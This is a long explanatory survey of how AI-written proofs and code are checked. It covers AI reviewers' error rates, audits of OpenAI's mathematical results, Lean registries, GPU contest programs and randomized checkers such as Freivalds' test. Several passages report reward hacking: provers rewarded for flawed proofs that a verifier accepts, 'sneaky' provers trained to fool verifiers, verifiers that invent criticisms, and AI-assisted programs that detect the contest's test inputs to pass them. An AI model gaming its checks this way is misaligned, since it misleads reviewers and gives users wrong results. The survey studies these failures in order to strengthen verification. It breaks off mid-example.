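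Small errors in formulas are hard to catch. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the flaws that Nguyen and colleagues planted in experiments, but only 47% of local changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index. A mistake of this type led OpenAI to withdraw three papers.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which describes a test with 100 planted errors in ten papers, lists this as its most important limitation. Language models also wrote many of the planted errors, and may tend to produce mistakes that other language models notice. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. These tests also used models that were already several months old by the end of 2026, so the best current reviewers probably miss fewer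 errors.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 5% of papers are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong papers and falsely flags 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 papers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong papers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct papers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged papers, 40 are wrong, or about 30%. Most flags are false alarms, even though the reviewer is fairly accurate, because correct papers are much more common than wrong ones. Of the 865 passed papers, 10 are wrong, so a pass lowers the chance of an error from 5% to about 1.2%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of flagged papers that are wrong to about 81%.

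The effect is stronger for rarer errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, which it treats as a realistic rate, more than 95% of the flags from some tools are false alarms.

Researchers know much less about false alarms than about misses. They can measure misses by planting errors and counting how many a reviewer finds, but measuring false alarms requires someone to judge whether each flag is justified. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this for all 316 flags that an AI checker had raised in 60 published papers. Automatic scoring is quicker but can mislead. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that SPOT counts every finding outside its list of known errors as false, even though some of these findings are real errors.

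Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on unaltered papers and had other AI models and programs judge the flags. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% of them were clearly false, because ordinary papers contain plenty of small flaws. The 2.8% is a share of flags, so it can't replace the 10% in the calculation above, which is a share of correct papers. If any flag counted as a rejection, almost every paper would fail. Someone therefore has to decide how serious an error must be for a paper to be rejected, as OSVerify's validator does for proofs.

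Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Of those raised by the stronger reviewers, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified these flags, so its mistakes could favour Skepthical over its competitors.

Users of these tools report both real finds and many poor comments. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had been offered PAT before submitting papers to two computer-science conferences, STOC and ICML. Of the authors surveyed, 12% of 124 at STOC and 35% of 733 at ICML said it had found a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. But only 56% of the STOC group and 65% of the ICML group said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. On a public version of OpenAIReview, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute 109 of the dislikes to false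 alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these votes may not be typical.

### Shared blind spots

How much a second reviewer reduces misses depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If its mistakes were independent, it would catch eight of the ten wrong papers that the first one passed in the example above, but it would also add about 86 false alarms. Language models learn from similar text by similar methods, so the second may overlook whatever the first overlooked. In the worst case it would catch none of the ten.

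AI reviewers often missed the same errors when Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six different models. Individually, the models missed between 28% and 67% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, all six would have missed the same error only about 0.7% of the time. They all missed 17% of the errors, which is better than the best model's 28% but more than 20 times the rate expected from independent misses.

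Similar training may not be the only reason reviewers miss the same errors. Some errors are hard for any reader to find, and some of the 17% may be planted "errors" that were not really wrong.

The best reply to the objection is to vary how the reviewers work as well as which model they use. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how often pairs of reviewers found the same astrophysics errors, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical results. Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions both use Claude models, but one retrieved the cited papers and the other wrote its own scripts. They scored 0.27 overall and about 0.04 on numbers and citations, where their findings were almost independent.

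A 2026 paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, also supports this reply. Nie and colleagues report that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro all missed a mistake in an early version. OSVerify found it. One case proves little, but it shows why 12 approvals from similar reviews should not count as 12 independent pieces of evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with the official reviews of 70 conference papers and found that human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs. Human reviewers wrote 80% of the comments about novelty and other issues that concern the whole paper, while the AI systems wrote most of the comments about claims, experiments and formulas.

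### Training a prover against a reviewer

Developers can also use a reviewer to train a prover to write better proofs. If they reward the prover when the reviewer, rather than a proof checker, accepts its proof, they can train on problems that have no formal statement or numerical answer. The prover could then hack the reward by writing wrong proofs that the reviewer accepts.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, is a detailed example of this approach. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians grade AI-written proofs of competition problems, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a verifier to describe a proof's problems and predict its grade. The reward for each prediction was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted grade and the human grade.

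A verifier could still earn full marks under this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the errors it described. So Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the criticisms were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing criticisms now lowered the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average score for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. Part of that rise could come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

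The prover then trained against the verifier. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the prover tended to rate its proof as correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's grade and 24% on the quality of the prover's own assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover accurately explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if the prover rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

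As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot and the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, AI systems supplied all the grades. The verifier checked each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the errors it reported were real. If none were confirmed, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues report that these grades agreed well with expert judgement. However, if every run overlooks an error, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct and teaches the next verifier to accept that error, so shared blind spots and persuasion can reinforce each other.

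Human experts graded the final proofs, which is the right way to test whether the proofs were correct or only convincing to the verifier. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks, and for the other problems it usually identified the real gaps. This is good evidence that, on competition problems, the prover had not simply learned to write flawed proofs that its verifier would accept. Research proofs are longer and harder for experts to grade.

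In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well a verifier can resist deliberate deception. They trained a small verifier on grade-school mathematics together with two kinds of prover. "Helpful" provers were rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" provers for incorrect ones that it accepted. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool because it learned from the attempts to deceive it. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful provers' solutions but worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions.

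Debate can help a reviewer by having a second model argue against the first. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Persuasion helped because each debater had a reason to expose the other's mistakes, whereas a lone prover has no opponent to do this.

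The evidence for debate about proofs is weaker. Nie and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss-120b debate proofs from Hard2Verify. At a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, voting after the debate caught 79% of the wrong proofs, compared with 69% for voting without one. Sending the errors raised in the debate to OSVerify's validator increased this to 85%, which is no better than OSVerify achieved without debate.

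## How should human review be organised and recorded?

If a referee reports only that a proof looks correct, nobody else can tell whether the referee rederived every estimate or skimmed the argument and trusted its author. Journal refereeing often leaves this unclear. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, cites the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson's opinion that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Interviews with editors of leading journals suggest that referees judge importance first and check correctness later, without guaranteeing it. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were more informative. After years of work, they reportedly said that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations, so readers knew which part still needed checking.

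### What a review should record

A reviewer should record the exact version of the manuscript and which parts they examined. They should list the steps they checked separately from those they accepted on trust, such as a theorem cited from another paper, so that the next reviewer can start with the unchecked steps. They should also disclose any help from AI, because two reviews that relied on the same model may share its mistakes.

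A named person should take responsibility for the verdict. In Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, this means someone who has checked the mathematics deeply enough to support it. The audit distinguishes reviews that people wrote without disclosed AI help, reviews that people wrote with disclosed help, and AI analyses that a person checked and adopted. It leaves a review unclassified if the record does not show its category, because a reviewer who mentions no AI may still have used it.

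### Four possible outcomes

Sienicki and Sienicki sort the findings of a review into four outcomes. Suppose that a proof relies on the sentence "by a standard estimate, the error is at most 1/n":

| Outcome | Definition | What the reviewer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a reproducible counterexample | For n = 5, the error is 2/5 |
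| Unresolved proof gap | A necessary step lacks enough justification for others to verify it | The cited source does not contain the estimate, and the reviewer cannot derive it |
| Expository omission | A derivation is missing or compressed, but a reader can recover it without changing the claim | The estimate follows from half a page of algebra |
| Verification incomplete | The reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge the step either way | The reviewer is not a specialist in such estimates and did not try to derive this one |

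A single verdict of "major revision" could mean that the author has to correct an error, supply an argument to fill a gap, or write out an omitted derivation. It could also mean that verification is incomplete, in which case the author may have nothing to fix and the editor needs another reviewer.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten August results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in fields from group theory to quantum information. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscript with the model's help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki examined the reviews that had accumulated by August 27 and found 18 assessments covering all ten chapters. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one each, and chapter 5 had the most, with three.

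The audit found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any chapter's principal result, but it surveyed existing reviews and did not reconstruct the proofs. The reviewers' methods were uneven. Some worked through constants and lemmas, while others concentrated on the structure of the argument or the match with the Lean statements. The 18 documents did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and the auditors had themselves contributed to the reviews.

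A reviewer can give a favourable assessment and still state precisely the limits of the check. One reviewer of chapter 1 recalculated a central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, and found the argument consistent, but stated that they had not rederived every estimate.

The most serious reservation is about Chapter 8, which concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The conjecture bounds the volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check, but offered no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to average the two recommendations and classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", with possible gaps. OpenAI's repository lists a Lean proof with no `sorry` for the principal result of every chapter, so the reservation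 mainly affects the written argument.

The auditors' early review of chapter 6 reported an error that was not in the manuscript. The chapter concerns players who play many rounds of a game at once, and one of its conditions requires the average chance of losing a remaining round to exceed a threshold δ. The manuscript writes losing as W with a bar over it and winning as W without the bar, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. If δ is 0.1 and the players lose 5% of such rounds, the real condition fails, but the altered one holds because they win 95%. The auditors' objection was sound for the formula they had read, and they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

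They argue that a withdrawn objection should stay on record with the reason for its withdrawal, so that nobody revives it. An AI reviewer working from extracted text could repeat the mistake behind the objection. Anyone who wants to object to a sign, an index or a bar should first compare the formula with the original page.

Reviewing a result for correctness also doesn't establish who deserves credit for it. The reviewers of chapter 5 accepted its proofs but asked for a clearer distinction between its new constructions and established methods. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports a stronger complaint from the mathematician Stephen Miller about the result on packing balls in high dimensions. Miller says the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. An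 OpenAI spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, but this doesn't identify a person whom a reader could ask about a particular step.

### Evidence from later research

Other mathematicians can support a result without reviewing its proof. How much their work helps depends on what would still hold if the original proof failed.

The chapter 3 result is a group that is not "sofic", meaning that simpler, finite structures cannot approximate it in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio soon used the same technical criterion to find a different source of examples, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom built on the work to construct more. People who reuse a method have to understand it and make it work in a new setting, so they have a good chance of noticing a flaw. But they may reuse only part of the proof, and a mistake in the shared criterion would affect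 their results too.

A later proof of a stronger theorem can support a result even if the first proof is wrong. Chapter 7 concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point in n dimensions. OpenAI proved that it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible. Zhao Song later raised the factor to n^(1/8 − ε), where ε can be any small positive number. For n = 1,000,000, the factor rises from about 1.04 to about 5.6 if ε is negligible. Any grid point within the smaller factor is also within the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this the strongest outside support for any of the ten results. The support would be weaker if Song's proof relied on OpenAI's.

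A second derivation supports only the claims that it also proves. In the case described in chapter 4, OpenAI disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture with an infinite family of groups, and the mathematician Zhou separately found a pair of groups that also disproves it. The conjecture is therefore false even if the critic who disputed OpenAI's groups is right, but the claim about an infinite family still depends on OpenAI's proof. Zhou disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, so the two derivations may not be fully independent.

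Related work can also leave the original proof unchecked. For chapter 8, a paper by J. Liu determines which shapes reach the maximum volume. This is a substantial addition, but it doesn't verify OpenAI's proof that no shape exceeds the maximum.

### How First Proof changed its procedure

Experts who favour a proof at first may reverse their judgment within days. In February, a group of mathematicians published *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research problems they had solved without releasing the proofs. OpenAI posted its attempts on February 14. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues thought six were probably correct, and that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

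After reading the organisers' commentary and the discussion among mathematicians, OpenAI had concluded by February 20 that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. It still thought at least five others were probably right. A published verdict should therefore give its date and list who had examined the proof by then.

The first round of First Proof had no formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. For a second round in June, the organisers recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how these referees graded 39 solutions from four AI systems. Each solution went to two or three referees, who saw an animal name such as Ocelot instead of the system's name. They rated the solution essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of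 major revisions, or rejected.

Referees often disagree about whether an error is minor, so the organisers gave them a practical test. A revision counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent specialist to fix the error without having the correction checked. Editors then combined the reports into one verdict and published the reports with their reasons. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions.

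These grades describe how much work a proof still needs, while the audit's outcomes describe what a reviewer has established. First Proof referees had no grade for "I could not check this step". The written reports can include this information, which is a good reason to publish them with the grades.

The reports also suggest that reviewers should concentrate on the hardest steps and on citations. AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. One solution to a probability problem relied on a false lemma that it attributed to the literature, and the referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma. Reviewers who accept citations on trust would miss such an error, so they should list the citations they did not look up.

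### Hierarchical proofs and blueprints

Several people can share the review of a long proof if its author makes the structure explicit. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed in the 1990s that authors write proofs as numbered steps, each with its own proof. That proof is either a short justification or a list of smaller steps, and it names the earlier steps it uses. Here is a small example in this style:

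```
Theorem: for every whole number n, n³ − n is divisible by 6.
1. n³ − n = (n − 1) · n · (n + 1).
     Proof: multiply out the right-hand side.
2. n³ − n is divisible by 2.
     2.1. One of n and n + 1 is even.
            Proof: they are consecutive.
     2.2. Step 2 follows from 1 and 2.1.
3. n³ − n is divisible by 3.
     3.1. One of n − 1, n and n + 1 is divisible by 3.
            Proof: they are three consecutive numbers.
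     3.2. Step 3 follows from 1 and 3.1.
4. The theorem follows from 2 and 3.
     Proof: 2 and 3 have no common factor.
```

One reviewer can check step 2 while another checks step 3, and both can take step 1 as given. A third has to check that steps 2 and 3 imply the theorem. If someone finds a mistake in 3.1, the references show that it affects steps 3 and 4 but not step 2. A mistake in step 1 affects everything after it.

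A reader who wants an overview of a hierarchical proof can stop at the top level, which consists of steps that the details have to prove. In an ordinary paper, the overview may not match the details. For example, one First Proof referee found a solution's summary of its strategy misleading, although the technical argument was right.

Hierarchical proofs take longer to write, and a writer can still leave out a dependency or justify a step badly. But stating each step separately makes omissions easier to see. Fukui, a psychiatrist, found such an omission in a claimed proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer had advised Fukui to formalize the proof in Lean, instead of looking for an error in it. To formalize the last step, Fukui had to state a claim that the manuscript had left unstated, and this revealed that the manuscript did not prove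 it.

Teams that formalize mathematics use a similar plan called a blueprint. It states each definition and lemma in ordinary mathematical language, links it to its Lean version and records which others it uses. Software by the mathematician Patrick Massot turns these records into a diagram that also shows which parts have finished Lean proofs. Terence Tao observes that contributors can prove one lemma without fully understanding the whole proof, and that mathematicians who do understand it can improve the blueprint without knowing the mechanics of Lean. In late 2023, Tao and collaborators used a blueprint to formalize a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a problem about sets of numbers and their sums, within weeks of the proof's publication.

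A reviewer traces an error in a blueprint by following the arrows from the faulty lemma to everything that uses it. If the authors forgot to draw an arrow, the reviewer may miss an affected result. Once the Lean code exists, a program can extract the dependencies from the proofs. A similar diagram for OpenAI's October release would have connected the manuscript with the sign error to the two manuscripts that used its construction.

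### The Palomar registry

Palomar, a public registry of Lean-verified results, opened in August 2026. The Lean FRO and the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics set it up, and Tao sits on its scientific advisory board. In *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new, Tao explains that people who are not Lean experts struggle to tell whether a repository proves what its authors claim.

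Each entry refers to a fixed version of the source files, identified by a 40-character code. This matters because authors can change a repository after someone has reviewed it. According to Palomar's instructions, submitters put the theorem statements in a file of at most 1,000 lines and keep the proofs elsewhere. They must also disclose the authors, sources, use of automation and any review, and say whether they formalized a published proof or found their own. Only an author or maintainer responsible for the work, or someone with their approval, may submit it.

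*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes two separate checks that Palomar then makes. The first uses comparator to establish mechanically that the proof proves the formal statement. In the second, an AI model compares that statement with the description in ordinary language. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the review comments. Tests by Qiu and colleagues suggest that the AI comparison is much less reliable than the mechanical check, so readers should treat a registered result as a proved formal statement with an AI opinion about its meaning.

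*Greedy Uniformity on Trees* (2026) gives an example of careful wording. It lists the nine theorems in its Palomar entry and notes that neither Lean nor Palomar provides peer review, establishes who proved a result first, or certifies that no stronger theorem is known.

Some Lean users want a stricter standard for human approval. *Definition of a peer-reviewed formalization* requires an independent, named Lean expert to approve the code in nine areas, including accuracy, readability, generality and citations. In February, *VibeRegistry / slopnet* (GasStationManager, 2026) announced an earlier registry project that combined automatic checks with sign-off by human experts on the theorem statements. A named expert's approval of the statement would add the most to a Palomar entry, because comparator has already checked the proof.

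### Adversarial review in Tau Ceti

A theorem can be hard to audit even within the 1,000-line limit, because its definitions may come from an imported library. Palomar allows imports from Tau Ceti, the AI-written library used in Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, but flags them prominently.

People decide what Tau Ceti should contain by writing and reviewing "roadmaps", which set out the mathematics to formalize. They also write the rules for reviewers. AI systems write the Lean code and review it. Each proposed change can add at most 3,000 lines and must pass automatic checks. AI reviewers then examine separate aspects, such as correctness, generality, attribution and naming, and return either "block", "changes requested" or "approval". The contributor can revise the code or dispute the comments and ask for another review.

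The review is adversarial because reviewers are instructed to look for particular faults, including misformalizations, vacuous statements and "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which means moving a difficulty elsewhere without resolving it. A misunderstanding shared by the AI writers and reviewers could still survive every round. The project has prototype tools that let people and AI models compare reviews, to measure which models and rules work best.

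Tau Ceti's maintainers distrust new AI-written definitions and don't expect the initial review to change that. They expect trust to grow as people prove more theorems from the definitions and connect them to other parts of mathematics. Human review is therefore most important for definitions that are rarely used.

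## How can a computation be trusted when nobody has read the code?

In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), held a public contest in QR factorization. This operation writes a matrix A as a product QR, where the columns of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Programs use it to fit models to data and to solve equations. The organisers invited entries from "you and your agents", and some participants built theirs with AI coding agents. The winning program ran 107 times faster than the contest's baseline, which calls a routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

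The five fastest programs passed every accuracy test in the contest. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, 2026) then ran them on 1,050 cases covering ten families of matrices, using the contest's own input generator and checker.

| Program | Cases failed, out of 1,050 | Families with failures, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 155 | 9 |
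| 2nd place | 46 | 2 |
| 3rd place | 327 | 9 |
| 4th place | 3 | 1 |
| 5th place | 357 | 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |

The checker requires every returned number to be finite and sets two accuracy conditions:

- **Factorization:** ‖R − QᵀA‖ ≤ 20nε‖A‖, so the factors have to reproduce A.
- **Orthogonality:** ‖QᵀQ − I‖ ≤ 100nε, so the columns of Q have to be perpendicular and of length 1.

Here n is the number of rows, Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged, I is the identity matrix, and ε is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the precision of the number format. The size of A, written ‖A‖, is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. For n = 1,000, the factorization error can be at most 0.24% of the size of A. Both conditions are necessary, because all-zero matrices Q and R would satisfy the factorization condition.

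The tolerances grow with the matrix size n, so the checker accepts larger errors on large matrices. Fountoulakis and colleagues tested this by rounding the input to a third of its normal precision before calling NVIDIA's routine. The checker rejected 619 of the 1,050 results, but only 49 of the 450 for matrices with 1,024 or more rows.

### How programs come to fit their tests

Four of the five programs contain code that detects how the contest's generator builds its matrices. At n = 1,024, one of them checks four matrices in a batch. If they appear to be the generator's nearly rank-deficient type, in which some columns add almost no new information, the program factors only 768 of the 1,024 columns of every matrix in the batch. This saves time and gives acceptable answers on the contest's inputs, but any unchecked matrix that needs all 1,024 columns would get a wrong answer.

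A program can also come to fit its tests without anyone intending it. *Auto-research with codex*, by the participant who came 12th of 183, describes more than 1,500 submissions in 14 days. He had to start by learning what QR factorization is. His coding agent could submit programs itself and received a verdict and timings for each matrix size. He repeatedly asked it which numerical tricks could exploit the "precision slack". A search like this keeps any change that passes the tests and saves time, even if the change causes errors on inputs the tests don't cover.

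*How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for the same operation in which one of the fastest entrants had read neither the problem's specification nor the code his language model wrote. Some of the leading programs crashed when other people tried them on matrix sizes outside the tests.

Demmel and colleagues design tests for programs that multiply matrices, and have repeatedly had to revise them. One test sets a few rows of the first matrix to zero. The usual method then gives exact zeros in the same rows of the product, while faster methods such as Strassen's leave small rounding errors there. But a program can quickly check for zero rows and fill in the zeros itself. They designed a later test to counter a trick that an audience member proposed during a talk. They aim to make the difficult inputs take so long to recognise that a program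 that looks for them is no longer fast. They have no proof that this works, and their tests can show that a program is inaccurate but not that it is accurate.

A larger audit found similar problems outside contests. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 AI-written GPU programs (the "kernels" of the title, unrelated to Lean's kernel) that another system had already accepted, and 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance, such as giving identical output on five runs. Most of the programs that failed had replaced an infinity or a "not a number" value, the result of operations like 0/0, with an ordinary number. Without the check for such replacements, the figure falls to 8.7%. Some of the programs may never have been meant to handle these values. But each was supposed to replace a routine that passes them on, and a user who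 relies on them to notice a failed calculation would no longer see them.

More tests help if they are new to the program. A program that fails on 15% of inputs, roughly the winner's rate in the audit, would pass 12 fresh random cases only 14% of the time. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs, like the one in fourth place, would pass them about 97% of the time. Around 1,000 fresh cases would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing that program fail at least once. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of inputs the generator produces.

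### Checking the answer instead of the program

The contest's checker would protect users much better if it ran on every answer. It would have rejected all 155 of the winner's bad results, and the user could then have called the slower baseline. But computing QᵀA takes about as much work as a factorization, so a full check could cancel the gain in speed.

Matrix multiplication has a much cheaper check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, describe his test of a claimed product C = AB:

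1. Choose a vector r at random, with each entry 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r and compare. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong. If they agree, repeat with a new r.

Each trial needs three products of a matrix and a vector, or about 3n² multiplications. Take this example from Ji and colleagues, in which a memory fault has swapped the columns of the product:

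```
A = | 2  3 |    B = | 1  -6 |    AB = | 5  6 |    C = | 6  5 |
    | 3  4 |        | 1   6 |         | 7  6 |        | 6  7 |
```

There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | Error caught |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | Error missed |

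One trial misses this error with probability 1/2, and no error is harder to catch. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. The trial misses the error only if Dr = 0, so the row of D containing d must give zero when multiplied by r. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing the entry that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two choices gives zero. Twenty independent trials therefore all miss an error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, the twenty trials take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion to compute the product again.

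The vector r has to be random, and the program must not have access to it before returning C. Comparing row sums amounts to always using r = (1, 1), which misses the swapped columns every time. A program that had r in advance could return a wrong C chosen to pass the check.

Rounding complicates the test, because A(Br) and Cr will differ slightly even when the program is correct. The user has to allow a small difference, which can hide small errors. Ji and colleagues draw the entries of r from a normal distribution instead of using only 0 and 1. With exact arithmetic, the chance of missing an error is then zero. With rounding, the chance depends on the size of the error. If the errors in one row of C are together 100 times the allowed difference, a single trial misses them less than 1% of the time.

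The saving also depends on the problem. *Maverick* (2026), which applies Freivalds' test to language models, notes that the test saves no work when the task is to multiply one matrix by one vector, because checking the answer takes as much work as computing it. Some errors can be repaired as well as detected. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) gives a way to find and correct a single wrong entry in the product of two n × n matrices in a number of steps proportional to n².

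The same idea works for QR factorization. A user can pick a random vector x, then compare Rx with Qᵀ(Ax) and Qᵀ(Qx) with x, which takes five matrix-vector products. Suppose the user runs the winning program, checks each answer this way, and uses the baseline for the 15% that fail. The average time is then about 1/107 + 0.15, or 16% of the baseline's time, plus the time for the checks. The combination is up to six times faster than the baseline, without anyone having to read the winning program's code.

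### Using a program to check itself

In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995), Blum and Kannan developed this approach into a general theory. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) credits them with judging correctness one input at a time instead of verifying the whole program. Their checkers can call the untrusted program again on related inputs. A checker always passes a correct program and very probably reports a fault if the answer being checked is wrong.

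In a classic example, a program has to decide whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points. Suppose it answers "different". The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the checker picked the first one. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program can only guess. The probability that it guesses right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

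If the program answers "same", the checker makes more calls to it to work out which points in the two networks correspond. It can then compare the networks connection by connection.

Checking requires extra runs of the program, and someone has to invent a checker for each problem, usually from a special mathematical property of that problem. According to a research-grant summary on Grantome, a checker shows with high probability that the program is correct on one input, while formal verification shows that it is correct on all inputs before it runs. The checker's guarantee is enough for a user who needs one particular answer, but not for an aircraft's control software, which can't simply stop when a check fails in flight.

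### Proof logs for SAT solvers

Some answers are easy to check only if the program also supplies a certificate, extra data that lets others check the answer without trusting the program. One example is the output of SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and mathematicians use them to search huge numbers of cases.

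If the answer is yes, the solver can give the values, and anyone can substitute them into the formula. If the answer is no, there are no values to show. Solvers therefore write a proof log, a list of conditions that follow from the formula and end in a contradiction. Take a formula with these four conditions:

```
1.  a or b
2.  a or not b
3.  not a or b
4.  not a or not b
```

The solver's log could have just two lines: "a" and "contradiction". To check the first line, the checker assumes that a is false. Condition 1 then requires b to be true, and condition 2 requires it to be false, so a must be true. The checker adds this to the list. Conditions 3 and 4 now require opposite values of b, which confirms the contradiction.

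Each step is this simple, even if the solver used complicated methods to decide which lines to write. The checker can therefore be a short program, and researchers have formally verified some checkers. The main drawback is the length of the log. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a colouring problem about Pythagorean triples, producing a log of about 200 terabytes. Checking a log can also take as long as finding the answer.

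A valid log proves that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula expresses the original question. If an engineer checking a chip for faults leaves out one of its operating conditions, the solver can correctly report that the formula has no solution even though the chip has a fault. As with formal statements in Lean, someone has to check the translation, or generate the formula with a program that has itself been checked.

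### Interval arithmetic

Most numerical answers are approximate, so a user needs to know how far they can be from the true value. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. If x is between 1.41 and 1.42, for example, then x² is between 1.9881 and 2.0164. The computer rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval still contains the true value after rounding. The method can also prove mathematical facts. If the final interval for a quantity lies entirely above zero, the quantity is positive.

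The intervals always contain the true value but can be much wider than necessary. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and a program computes x(1 − x). Both factors are between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a result between 0 and 1. The real maximum is 0.25, because x and 1 − x cannot both be large, but the method treats them as unrelated. Splitting the range of x into four equal parts and computing an interval for each lowers the upper limit to 0.375. More parts would bring it closer to 0.25 but require more computation. Even without splitting, each operation has to produce two limits, and a multiplication may need four products.

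Intervals are especially useful for certifying the answer to a set of equations. It might seem enough to substitute the answer and see whether the equations nearly hold, but this can be misleading:

```
x +        y = 2
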